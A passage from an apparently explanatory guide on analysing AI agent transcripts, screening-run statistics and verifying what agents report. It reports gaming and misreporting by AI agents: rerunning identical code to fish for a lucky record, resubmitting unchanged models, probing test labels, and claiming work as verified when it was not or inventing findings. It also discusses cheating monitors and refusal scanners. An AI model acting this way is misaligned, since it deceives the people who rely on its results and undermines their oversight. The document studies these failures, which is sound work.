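She starts with a random sample of 30 attempts. If a fault affects 9% of attempts, the sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one example. She then picks out attempts that hit the token limit or produced tool errors, since these often indicate a problem with the harness. She also reads successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut. Finally, she reads attempts at tasks that the old snapshot solved and the new one failed. The sample has to include successes because a leaked answer usually turns a failure into a pass. For long transcripts, reading the beginning and end is sometimes enough.

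From her notes she writes a set of categories, each with a definition and the evidence that an agent must supply:

| Category | What belongs in it | What the agent must quote |
|---|---|---|
| Harness fault | Something outside the model's control stopped or misled it | The error or the cut-off text |
| Broken task | A correct solution can't pass the task as written | The instruction and the check that conflict with each other |
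| Grader error | The grader rejected a good answer or accepted a bad one | The answer and the grader's reason |
| Refusal or giving up | The model declined, or stopped with time and tokens left | The message where it stopped |
| Shortcut or leaked answer | The model passed without doing the intended work | The command that found or faked the answer |
| Model error | The model had what it needed and got the task wrong | The first wrong step |
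| Other | Anything that fits no other category | The passage that doesn't fit, with an explanation |

When more than one category fits, the agent should choose the earliest cause. If a tool breaks and the model then gives up, the attempt counts as a harness fault. Hardware problems have no category because a transcript seldom identifies the processor, so they have to be found by comparing settings. The list includes "other" because 30 transcripts won't contain every kind of failure. Dubois and colleagues recommend such a category to reveal new patterns. If many failures end up there, she reads those transcripts and revises the list.

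### Having agents classify every transcript

The main agent can now divide the 1,000 transcripts among subagents and give each subagent the categories, clear examples of what does and doesn't belong in each category, and a known solution to each task. Without the solution, a subagent may struggle to tell a broken task from a hard one.

Dubois and colleagues describe several mistakes models make when reading transcripts. Some models start solving the task in the transcript instead of classifying it, so the instruction has to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. Others report content that isn't there, which is less likely if they have to cite the relevant messages. Models also often struggle with long transcripts, and splitting these into parts helps. Dubois and colleagues also advise having the model write its explanation before it chooses a label, so that a person can see where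 it misunderstood the categories. They say much of this advice comes from informal experience and call for proper experiments.

Having several models review a transcript can be better than relying on one. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript and rate their confidence in every suspected type of cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5. This filters out some false alarms, but it can also remove a correct warning that only one model raised. For example, ratings of 9, 2 and 2 average 4.3, so the case isn't counted.

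In one researcher's account of a small experiment, only one of eight subagents flagged a data problem that affected 68% of the runs. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the work in about a day, with about two hours of the researcher's time. It collected 400 model responses and gave 50 to each subagent, which read the design of the experiment before judging the responses. If the affected responses were spread evenly, each subagent had about 34 of them in its batch.

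The subagents' job was to judge the responses, so the other seven may have paid little attention to whether the data were sound. If each had a one-in-eight chance of flagging the problem, there was about a 34% chance (0.875⁸) that none would. This is one anecdote, and the researcher still thought the subagents judged better than a script that sends each response to a model with a short prompt. But it suggests that adding subagents gives limited protection against problems they weren't asked to look for.

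A researcher can separately ask each subagent whether anything seems wrong with the data or the harness, and read every answer instead of averaging them. She can also plant a few transcripts with a known fault in every batch. If a subagent misses them, she has another subagent read that batch.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

Researchers can use existing tools such as Docent for some of this work. Transluce, a research organization, released a technical preview of Docent in March 2025 and a public alpha later. A researcher can call it from Claude Code and ask a question in ordinary language. Transluce's *Docent Agent* gives the example of comparing two versions of a model, finding where one got worse, and reading the failed attempts to explain why. The resulting report cites the runs behind each claim.

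Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) treats such an investigation as data analysis that combines counting and reading, which Transluce's software separates. Query steps filter and count records and give the same result every time, while reading steps use a language model to judge the text. This separation helps people check the results. A query can count the attempts that hit the token limit, but counting those in which the model gave up too early depends on a language model's judgment, which somebody has to compare with a person's. Transluce also provides tools for recording human labels and for turning a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed rules that a model can apply.

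The AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free program that uses scanners to analyse transcripts. A scanner takes part of a transcript and returns a result, such as yes or no, a category or a count. It can be a text search or a language model with instructions. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the program can also check scanners against human labels and read Claude Code transcripts. A lab can therefore use it to study its own agents' work as well as its models' test results.

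Dubois and colleagues demonstrate Scout on Cybench. They had a model attempt each of the 40 challenges ten times, and its success rate was unexpectedly low. In some failed attempts, the agent had called key steps too dangerous or stopped partway. The team first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used other words. They then had a language model classify each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal.

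The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals, measured against human labels. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The scanner also assigned the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time.

These results probably overstate how well a scanner would do on a new problem. The researcher labeled the examples alone. The team also used the validation results to widen its definition of an indirect refusal, then tested the revised scanner on the same examples, so the second test wasn't independent. It's also unclear which model produced the score, because the paper says the scanner used GPT-5 but reports the result for Claude Sonnet 4. Refusals are also relatively easy to recognize. For the harder problem of cheating, the AI Security Institute tested its automated monitor on cases that people had found by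 hand, and it presents its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Correcting the agent's count

The researcher's agent flags 120 of the 1,000 attempts, or 12%, as harness faults. She can't treat 12% as the true fault rate, because some flags are false alarms and the agent misses some faults. Suppose she has tested the agent on transcripts labeled by people, and it caught 80% of the faulty attempts and cleared 95% of the sound ones.

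If *r* is the true share of faulty attempts, the agent should flag 80% of that share plus 5% of the rest:

0.80*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*) = 0.12.

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07/0.75 ≈ 9.3%.

So about 93 attempts were faulty. The agent caught roughly 75 of them and missed 18 or 19. The other 45 of its 120 flags were false alarms. That is more than a third, even though the agent clears 95% of sound attempts, because sound attempts far outnumber faulty ones. If the researcher threw out every flagged attempt, she would lose 45 sound ones and keep 18 or 19 faulty ones.

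The corrected rate depends heavily on the 95% figure. If that figure comes from the agent clearing 95 of 100 sound transcripts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 1% to 13%. An error in the 80% figure matters much less. If the agent caught 72% or 88% of the faults, the corrected rate would be 10.4% or 8.4%. When faults are rare, she should therefore spend most of her labeling time on sound transcripts.

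Both figures may also change from one test to another, since a different model or a new set of tasks can produce transcripts that are harder to read. To avoid relying on old figures, she can label some transcripts from the current run. If she reads 50 flagged attempts and finds 31 faulty, and reads 100 unflagged ones and finds 2 faulty, she can estimate the total as

120 × 31/50 + 880 × 2/100 = 92,

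or 9.2%. One more fault among the 100 unflagged attempts would add almost nine to the total, so she should read more of those if she needs a precise figure. Dubois and colleagues recommend that the person who labels the transcripts shouldn't see the agent's answer first. They also stress reading transcripts that the agent did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns how many faults it misses.

She can now estimate how much of the drop from 61% to 52% comes from the harness. If all 93 faulty attempts failed, the 520 successes came from the 907 sound attempts, a success rate of 57%. On this estimate, the fault accounts for about five of the nine points. This assumes the earlier run didn't have the same fault. If the fault occurred equally often in both runs, it would explain little of the drop, so she has the agent classify the old transcripts too. The estimate also assumes the model would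 have done as well on the faulty attempts as on the others. It might have done worse, because long, difficult tasks give a harness more opportunities to fail.

### Fixing the fault and rerunning the test

A rerun avoids these assumptions. After repairing the harness, the researcher tests both snapshots again on all the tasks, with the same settings. Repeating only the failed attempts would give the model a second chance at those tasks and raise its score. She also keeps the old results under a separate name so nobody mixes them with the new ones.

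Anthropic's experience with its training-speed test shows why old models need a rerun too. The score is the original training time divided by the fastest time Claude achieves. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that all past runs had a fault. The training time depended on the processor, but nobody had fixed the processor type, so a run could get any of several. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on a single type, averaging about 30 attempts per model. The table gives the speedups for six of the models:

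| Model | Published | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 | +32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 | −0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 | +2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33 | 35.52 | +59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 | +46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 | +43% |

A slower processor slows both versions of the program, but it can still greatly reduce the measured speedup, because optimization can leave the processor with a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose a program takes 604 seconds, of which the processor accounts for 4 and the specialized AI chips for 600. Claude cuts the chips' part to 6 seconds, so the program takes 10 seconds and the speedup is about 60. On a processor half as fast, the original takes 608 seconds and the new version takes 14, so the speedup falls to about 43, even though Claude's work is just as good.

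This invented example fits Mythos Preview, but it can't explain the whole table. Opus 4 cut the original time only to between a quarter and a third, far less of a reduction than Mythos Preview achieved, and still gained 32%, while Opus 4.6 hardly changed. The processors each model happened to get may explain some of this. Anthropic also calls the earlier software the "previous evaluation pipeline", so the rerun may have differed in other ways.

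In the published figures, Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.6 by 35%, but in the rerun Sonnet 4.6 was 16% ahead. Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest model, scored 69.61 on the fixed processor, which is 64% above the published score for Mythos Preview but only 14% above that model's rerun score. If Anthropic had fixed the test and run it only on Mythos 5, the 64% gap could have looked like a sudden jump in a measure that the company follows for signs of accelerating AI research.

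The card doesn't specify who found the fault, so it is no evidence that agents can find this kind of problem. It does show how transcripts can help explain a score once the hardware is right. In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 32.64, well below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its transcripts showed that it typically stopped after one round of further improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the low average seems to reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

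Copying errors can survive all these checks. The published figure for Sonnet 4.6 in the table comes from the original analysis, because the model's own card mistakenly printed 16.53, which is the published score of Opus 4.5. Somebody may have copied the wrong number. The speedup of about 52 for Mythos Preview in *When AI builds itself* matches neither of the model's scores in the table. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which run it came from.

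### Choosing what to investigate next

Most of this work consists of small decisions, such as whether to suspect the grader or the harness and which transcripts to read next. Anthropic tested how well models make such decisions in the same study it used to check its judge for favoritism. It took real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had an open-ended problem, such as a poor score or a training run that kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher started in an unproductive direction before the session got back on track.

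Each model saw only the work up to that moment, while the judge knew how the session ended. On the 129 detours, the judge preferred the next step from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, to the researcher's step 51% of the time. With Mythos Preview, the share had risen to 64% by April 2026. On the 127 moments where the researcher's step had been strong, the share was only about 20%.

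Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researcher's step had turned out badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. The 64% therefore doesn't mean the model has better judgment than a researcher. The other 127 moments have the opposite bias, because it is hard to improve on a step that worked. Anthropic acknowledges that the detours don't allow a like-for-like comparison between people and models.

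How well a model would do over a whole investigation depends on how often researchers take detours. If one moment in five is a detour and the rest are strong steps, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% = 29% of the time. It would prefer the model's suggestion more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the moments were detours. Anthropic gives no result for the many steps in real sessions that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

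The comparison between models is more informative. Every model was tested on the same 129 moments and had the same advantage over the researcher, so the rise from 51% to 64% probably reflects better suggestions. With so few moments, though, the rise is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The judge also knew how each case ended, so a proposal that resembles what finally worked may win even if it was a lucky guess, and a reasonable test that would have ruled out a wrong explanation may lose.

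A researcher in the middle of an investigation doesn't know whether she is on a detour. If she always followed the model's advice, she would give up many good steps to avoid a few bad ones. A cautious way to use the advice is to start a new session when several ideas in a row have failed, give the agent the evidence without her current theory, and ask for other causes and a test for each. She loses little by trying a test that takes ten minutes, but before one that takes two days of training, she should ask what result would prove the suggestion wrong.

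## Comparing variants in screening runs

An investigation often ends with several possible fixes and too little computing power to test them all fully. In the invented case, the researcher screens eight training mixtures on 50 questions each, then tests the best two on all 400. The short test only has to rank the mixtures well enough for a good one to reach the final two.

Using a small set of questions to narrow eight mixtures to two is less reliable than it looks. The standard error of a score measures how far chance typically moves it from its true value. For a mixture that answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, on 50 questions and 2 points on 400. Suppose one mixture is really 5 points better than the other seven, which are equally good. If each mixture gets its own 50 questions, the best one reaches the final two only about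 55% of the time.

### How luck picks a winner

Screening also inflates the score of whichever variant wins. Suppose she tests ten mixtures on 400 questions each, and all ten have a true score of 80%. By chance, some score 78% and some 82%, and she picks the highest. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard errors above the mean on average, so the winner scores about

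80 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 83%.

It appears 3 points better than it is, even though every test was sound. On new questions it would score about 80% again.

The more variants she tries, the larger the error becomes. The table assumes equally good variants and a standard error of 2 points.

| Variants tried | Average overstatement of the best score | Overstatement that luck exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
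| 1 | 0 points | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 7.8 points |

Agents make comparisons like those in the lower rows common. If each variant took half a day of her own work, she might stop at ten, but an agent can write and launch 100 overnight. Retraining and retesting each of ten mixtures ten times and keeping only the best scores makes a lucky result about as likely as testing 100 mixtures would. She would need about 1,060 questions instead of 400 to bring the average overstatement for 100 variants back down to 3 points.

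In practice, variants do differ, and the top scorer is usually still the best choice. If true quality varies between variants with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the standard error is *σ*, the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is about

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

If the true scores of ten variants and the noise in their screening scores both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring variant would appear about 4.4 points better than the average variant but would really be about 2.2 points better. A researcher can reasonably pick that variant, but shouldn't quote its screening score as its true score.

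### Rules to set before the first run

The researcher can prevent most of this by making a few decisions before she sees any results. These precautions take little effort because agents can run the extra tests and keep the records.

She first gives every mixture the same three seeds, the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at tuning its settings. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data. She then compares the mixtures' average results over the three seeds. If the number of tuning attempts weren't fixed, an agent might give a promising mixture twenty and the others two, and the promising one would probably score best even if it were no better.

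She also tests every mixture on the same questions, which allows a paired comparison. Suppose mixtures A and B get the same result on 364 of 400 questions, A alone is right on 24, and B alone is right on 12. A leads by 12 questions, or 3 points. Only the 36 questions where they differ contribute noise, so the standard error of the difference is about

√(24 + 12) / 400 = 1.5 points.

With separate sets of 400 questions it would be 2.8 points, and she would need about 1,400 questions per mixture to get it down to 1.5. In the screening run with 50 questions, pairing that works this well raises the better mixture's chance of reaching the final two from about 55% to nearly 80%. But pairing only reduces the luck in the choice of questions. Training the same mixture twice with different seeds still produces two different models, so she needs several seeds.

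Next she sets a stopping rule, such as three seeds and 400 questions per mixture. Without one, the agent could keep testing until the result looks good. Suppose two mixtures are equally good, and the agent checks the gap between their scores after each of ten equal batches of questions. If it stops as soon as the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, it will declare a winner about 19% of the time, compared with 5% if it checks only once.

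The program that launches the runs should log every one, including those the agent abandoned, because a summary may include only the good ones. The number of variants tried affects how to interpret the best score. A score 5 points above the current mixture's true score would be surprising if only one variant had been tried, but the best of 100 variants that are just as good as the current mixture would score that high on average by luck.

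Finally, she runs the winner and the current mixture again with new seeds and new questions, and reports the result of this confirmation run instead of the screening score. She hasn't used the new questions to choose anything, so luck is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it. But if the winner fails and she tests the runner-up, then the next, until one passes, she is screening again, and luck is more likely to have raised the passing score than lowered it.

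### 160 more runs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which a user asked Claude to make some code faster. After it finished optimizing, Claude ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code under names like "grind" and "finalgrind". It recorded one result of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", although its own notes listed a stable median of about 7.58.

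The record was 1.4% faster than the median, or about two standard deviations. If timings follow a normal distribution, a single run is at least that fast about 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of 160 identical runs is that fast is

1 − 0.977¹⁶⁰ ≈ 97%.

On average, three or four of the 160 would be that fast, so the record is no evidence that the code improved. The calculation is approximate, because some of the experiments did change the code and timings are rarely quite normally distributed. Other programs can slow a run down a lot, but very little can speed it up, so unusually fast runs may be rarer than calculated.

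Claude's reasoning indicates it recognized the noise. It dismissed a result of 7.656 as "within noise" and then decided to rerun the code to try for a new record. Later it planned eight more runs "to get a lucky low". Explaining statistics to the agent would therefore probably not have helped. The user could instead have asked for the median of 20 runs of the old code and 20 of the new, which would have removed the reward for extra runs. Some programmers prefer the fastest time because interference only adds to it. That is defensible if both versions get the same number of runs.

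Anthropic considers the case representative of broader problems but gives no rate. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents searched for better ways to train models, provides a rough one. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents' model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

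### The weak-to-strong study

Agents can also run the whole search, proposing variants, testing them and deciding what to try next. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an April 2026 Anthropic project in which agents did this to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model, or teacher, had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the strong model, or student, had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher labeled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train the student without the correct labels.

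The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student at 64.6% would score 0.23 and one at 79.4% would score 0.97. The two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then searched for another five days and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. The agents' work cost $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

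The agents could send predictions to a separate server for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set essentially became a validation set, used to choose between methods, so it no longer gave an independent score. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also changed single answers to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

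Luck in a single selection is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If 1,000 methods were equally good, the best score would overstate its method's quality by 3.2 standard errors on average, so the standard error would have to be about 0.23 for luck to produce the whole 0.74 rise. In the example above, that is 4.6 points of accuracy, about twice the standard error of a test with 400 questions. But a chain of lucky seeds, each used to train the next model, could add more than a single selection does, so tests on new data are better evidence than this estimate.

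Wen and colleagues ran such tests by applying two of the agents' methods to math and coding tasks, where the model had to judge whether a solution was correct. They tuned the settings but did not change the methods. The top method scored 0.94 on math. It scored only 0.47 on coding, but that was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse, because it relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which are much weaker for code. The top method therefore does more than exploit one dataset, although tuning its settings may have inflated the new scores somewhat.

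Testing on new problems for the same task can leave a shortcut undetected. Wen and colleagues had kept math and coding out of the main search because agents found ways to solve those tasks without the teacher. Those shortcuts also worked on test problems from outside the training distribution, such as harder coding questions. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, it tested a method that had scored 0.78 in the search, although Anthropic wrote in its summary that the trial used the agents' most effective method. The method tested estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from which reply the strong model prefers, and uses those estimates to correct the labels. On the production data, the strong model's preferences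 were too weak to be useful, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of measuring them would have helped. Anthropic's later statement that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models" is fair, but the trial is only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97, because it didn't test that method.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a larger search with stricter rules. They chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions. Examples include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for a way to train the behavior out of a small open model.

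Every method got the same budget of one chip and about 30 minutes of training. Before each training run, the agent wrote a description of its method without any results. The system froze this text so that the agent couldn't change it afterwards, and another model checked that the code matched the description. A shared ranking listed the scores. The agents knew which public tests they were trying to improve on but never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train on answers from a stronger model.

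For each failure there were three to five such tests. On each one, a method's result was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that it closed:

(trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 5% of the gap on three tests, the geometric mean is (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05)^(1/3), or about 26%, while the ordinary average is 42%. If the method closes none of the gap on one of the tests, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving on one test alone.

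Chen and colleagues also tried searches that scored methods on a single test. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the test it was optimized for. It also did well on another test, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a third and widened the gap by 12% on a fourth. For jailbreaks, three teams each optimized for a different test. All three improved their results on their own test, but the average change on tests they had not seen was close to zero.

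The share of the gap that the main searches closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Each figure is the best of up to about 200 noisy scores, so it is probably somewhat too high. Results on the hidden tests are more reliable. The agents never saw these tests, one for each of the ten failures, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all of them.

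Chen and colleagues then used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test to evaluate their choice. They used Petri, an auditing program in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behavior and a judge scores the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length, and also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

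However, reaching the top of the ranking may have added little. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered it to 5.4 and the winner to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the public tests, or such small models, may limit how far a method can improve behavior in the audit, and they caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question. Luck could also have affected the order near the top of the ranking. The search was good at finding a method that works, but its ranking of the best ones is less trustworthy.

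### Noise in the safeguards and comparisons

Noise can also hide damage to a model's capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it reduced the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions so much that the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. In practice, this let through drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten are. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues themselves say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

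A limit is another way for luck to affect selection. In a separate week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted 227 trained versions. The winner passed the limit on needless refusals by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Twelve versions had higher safety scores but failed that limit. With so many submissions, some will pass or fail by luck, so a winner that barely passed needs fresh tests of both its refusals and its safety.

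The comparison with people has a selection problem too. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise them after seeing results. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best method from each agent search closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average across all six human ideas was 20%. Anthropic says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea, but Claude's came from more than 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest using agents to find promising methods and people to refine them.

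Whole searches also vary by chance. To see which tools helped, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with some of them removed. After 150 methods, the full setup had closed 23.3% of the gap, and a version with a saved literature review but no internet access had closed 29.4%. Removing internet access probably didn't help, because each setup ran only once in this comparison and repeats of the same setup differed by more than these setups did. They had stronger evidence from another comparison, in which 30 searches started from a human idea and 30 let the agents choose where to start. The results were similar. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, different starting directions seemed to help a lot, but Wen and colleagues compared only one team of nine agents with another. The two studies also tested different kinds of guidance, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

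Chen and colleagues also tried a search directly on a production-scale model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

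This result is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, perhaps because the agent searched on the large model instead of transferring a method from a small one. But the agent was optimizing its Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Before using such data in a main training run, a lab would need to retrain with new seeds and run an audit that was not used in the search.

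## Checking what an agent reports

A confirmation run protects a researcher from a lucky score, but not from an agent that misstates what it did. She usually reads a summary of a page or less, though the agent may have run hundreds of commands. She can't repeat all that work, so she needs to know which of the agent's statements tend to be wrong and which checks are worth her time.

### How reports mislead

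Anthropic uses four tags to label the lapses described in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. *Fabrication* means inventing key details. Claude did this when it named the wrong model as a dataset's source and claimed to have verified the name, and when it reported that it was watching code changes although nothing was running. *Skipped cheap verification* means stating a guess as fact when a quick check could have settled it. *Ignored correction* means repeating a mistake after the user or a memory file has corrected it, as Claude did with the function it kept proposing. *Instruction failure* means ignoring or forgetting a key instruction, as in the three-day session where Claude ran the scan but never looked at the bill.

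An agent's report can present an unchecked assumption as a design decision. One user asked Claude to display the selected language in the dictation mode of Anthropic's app. Claude added the display to the main chat but left out the Claude Code screens because it assumed they had no language setting. Its summary then listed the omission among the design decisions the user might want to change. When the user asked about it, Claude read the code and found that those screens do use a language. Nothing in the summary looked like a factual claim, so a reader would have had little reason to check it.

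For the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic grouped similar lapses and counted them:

| What Claude did | Uses, out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction, format rule or required step | 4 |
| Invented key details that it never observed | 3 |

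One of the 16 involved an automated revenue report. After rebuilding it, Claude checked its structure, its data types and a simulation of its permissions. Claude was also supposed to run the report but didn't, yet it told the user that the work was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the report immediately and got an error.

These counts are not error rates. Many of the 886 everyday uses probably contained no claim that anything had been verified. If only 300 did, the 16 false claims would give a rate of 5.3% rather than 1.8%. Claude searched the transcripts with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that would surprise or concern colleagues. This search could have missed false claims that nobody noticed, since the transcript may contain no sign of them. In every example of a false claim that Anthropic prints, the error came to light because something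 broke or the user objected. If the search found only half of the false claims, the rate in the same 300 uses would be 10.7%. But a session can contain dozens of claims, so the rate per claim could be much lower.

Anthropic's examples of ordinary work suggest that the search caught only the more serious lapses. The card describes four sessions, chosen because the value of the work was near the median for its category. Two of the four contain a false claim. In one, the translation job, Claude wrongly said that an earlier run had verified the work. In the other, Claude confidently told an engineer that customers' copies of a toolkit lack two built-in search programs, and the engineer corrected it. Four sessions are far too few to estimate a rate, but two in four is far above the roughly 7% of uses in the table's three rows about false claims. Anthropic still calls both sessions largely successful,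 which is reasonable because the user caught the error each time.

A rate is even harder to estimate from the Opus 4.8 card, because Anthropic doesn't report how many problems people flagged in the 5,600 sessions. Readers also can't tell from the two cards which model misreports more often, because people searched one set and Claude searched the other.

Later models have not clearly solved the problem. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. But in tests of its successor, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, even though it is more accurate overall. A model that declines fewer questions can give more correct answers and more false ones. For example, an older model might get 50 of 100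 questions right and 20 wrong and decline 30, while a newer one gets 65 right and 23 wrong and declines 12. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 still far from able to replace its researchers, but that judgment covers the whole job and doesn't measure how often the model makes false reports.

### Two claims that nobody had tested

The Claude Mythos Preview card includes most of the exchange about the harness's one-word placeholder reply, in which Claude contradicted itself. The placeholder kept two user messages from appearing in a row. Claude first agreed with the user, correctly, that Anthropic's interface accepts consecutive user messages. It then guessed that the placeholder was there to help with caching, which avoids processing the same text twice.

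Before it reversed that answer, Claude rightly rejected the caching explanation in its reasoning and wrote "Let me check", but it only recalled the outdated documentation. It also gave the user a new explanation for the placeholder, that the harness works with several companies' models and so follows the strictest company's rule.

When the user asked for a test, sending two messages in a row worked both through the harness's software library and directly on Anthropic's interface. Claude concluded that it had been "wrong on all counts", but its original answer about the interface had been correct. The test didn't show why somebody had added the placeholder, and Claude could only guess.

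Here, questioning Claude without asking for a test led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The same thing happened with the misidentified model, where Claude had the correct name until the researcher questioned it. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that "Are you sure?" is a poor check, because the agent can respond with another guess, which is harder to do when asked for a test.

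In the other case, the false claim was about Claude's own work. A user was looking for bugs in a new feature that stores customers' access credentials in vaults, and Claude was helping to write up the findings. One possible problem was that two vaults might each hold a credential with the same name, making it unclear which one an agent would receive. Claude opened a test session to investigate but did nothing in it. Anthropic found that Claude still stated in the report that the choice of credential was "indeterminate" and that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials.

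That would be a serious security hole. Sixty turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof of a collision. Claude checked the test session and found no events. It admitted that the word "indeterminate" implied it had watched the system choose unpredictably, when it had never looked.

The collision might still be real, but the empty session shows that the report contained a guess where readers would expect a finding. Engineers could have spent days repairing a leak that didn't exist, or dismissed a real one after learning that nobody had tested it. Opening the session's log before filing the report would have taken seconds.

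### Checks in order of cost

In the invented case, the researcher asked an agent to count the documents that the harness had cut short. Suppose the agent reports that the harness cut 31 of the 200 documents, and that the model declined to answer 2 of the other 169 questions before training and 13 after. It adds that it has verified its script. She already knew about the 13 from her own reading, but the 31 and the 2 are new to her. She starts with the checks that take the least of her time.

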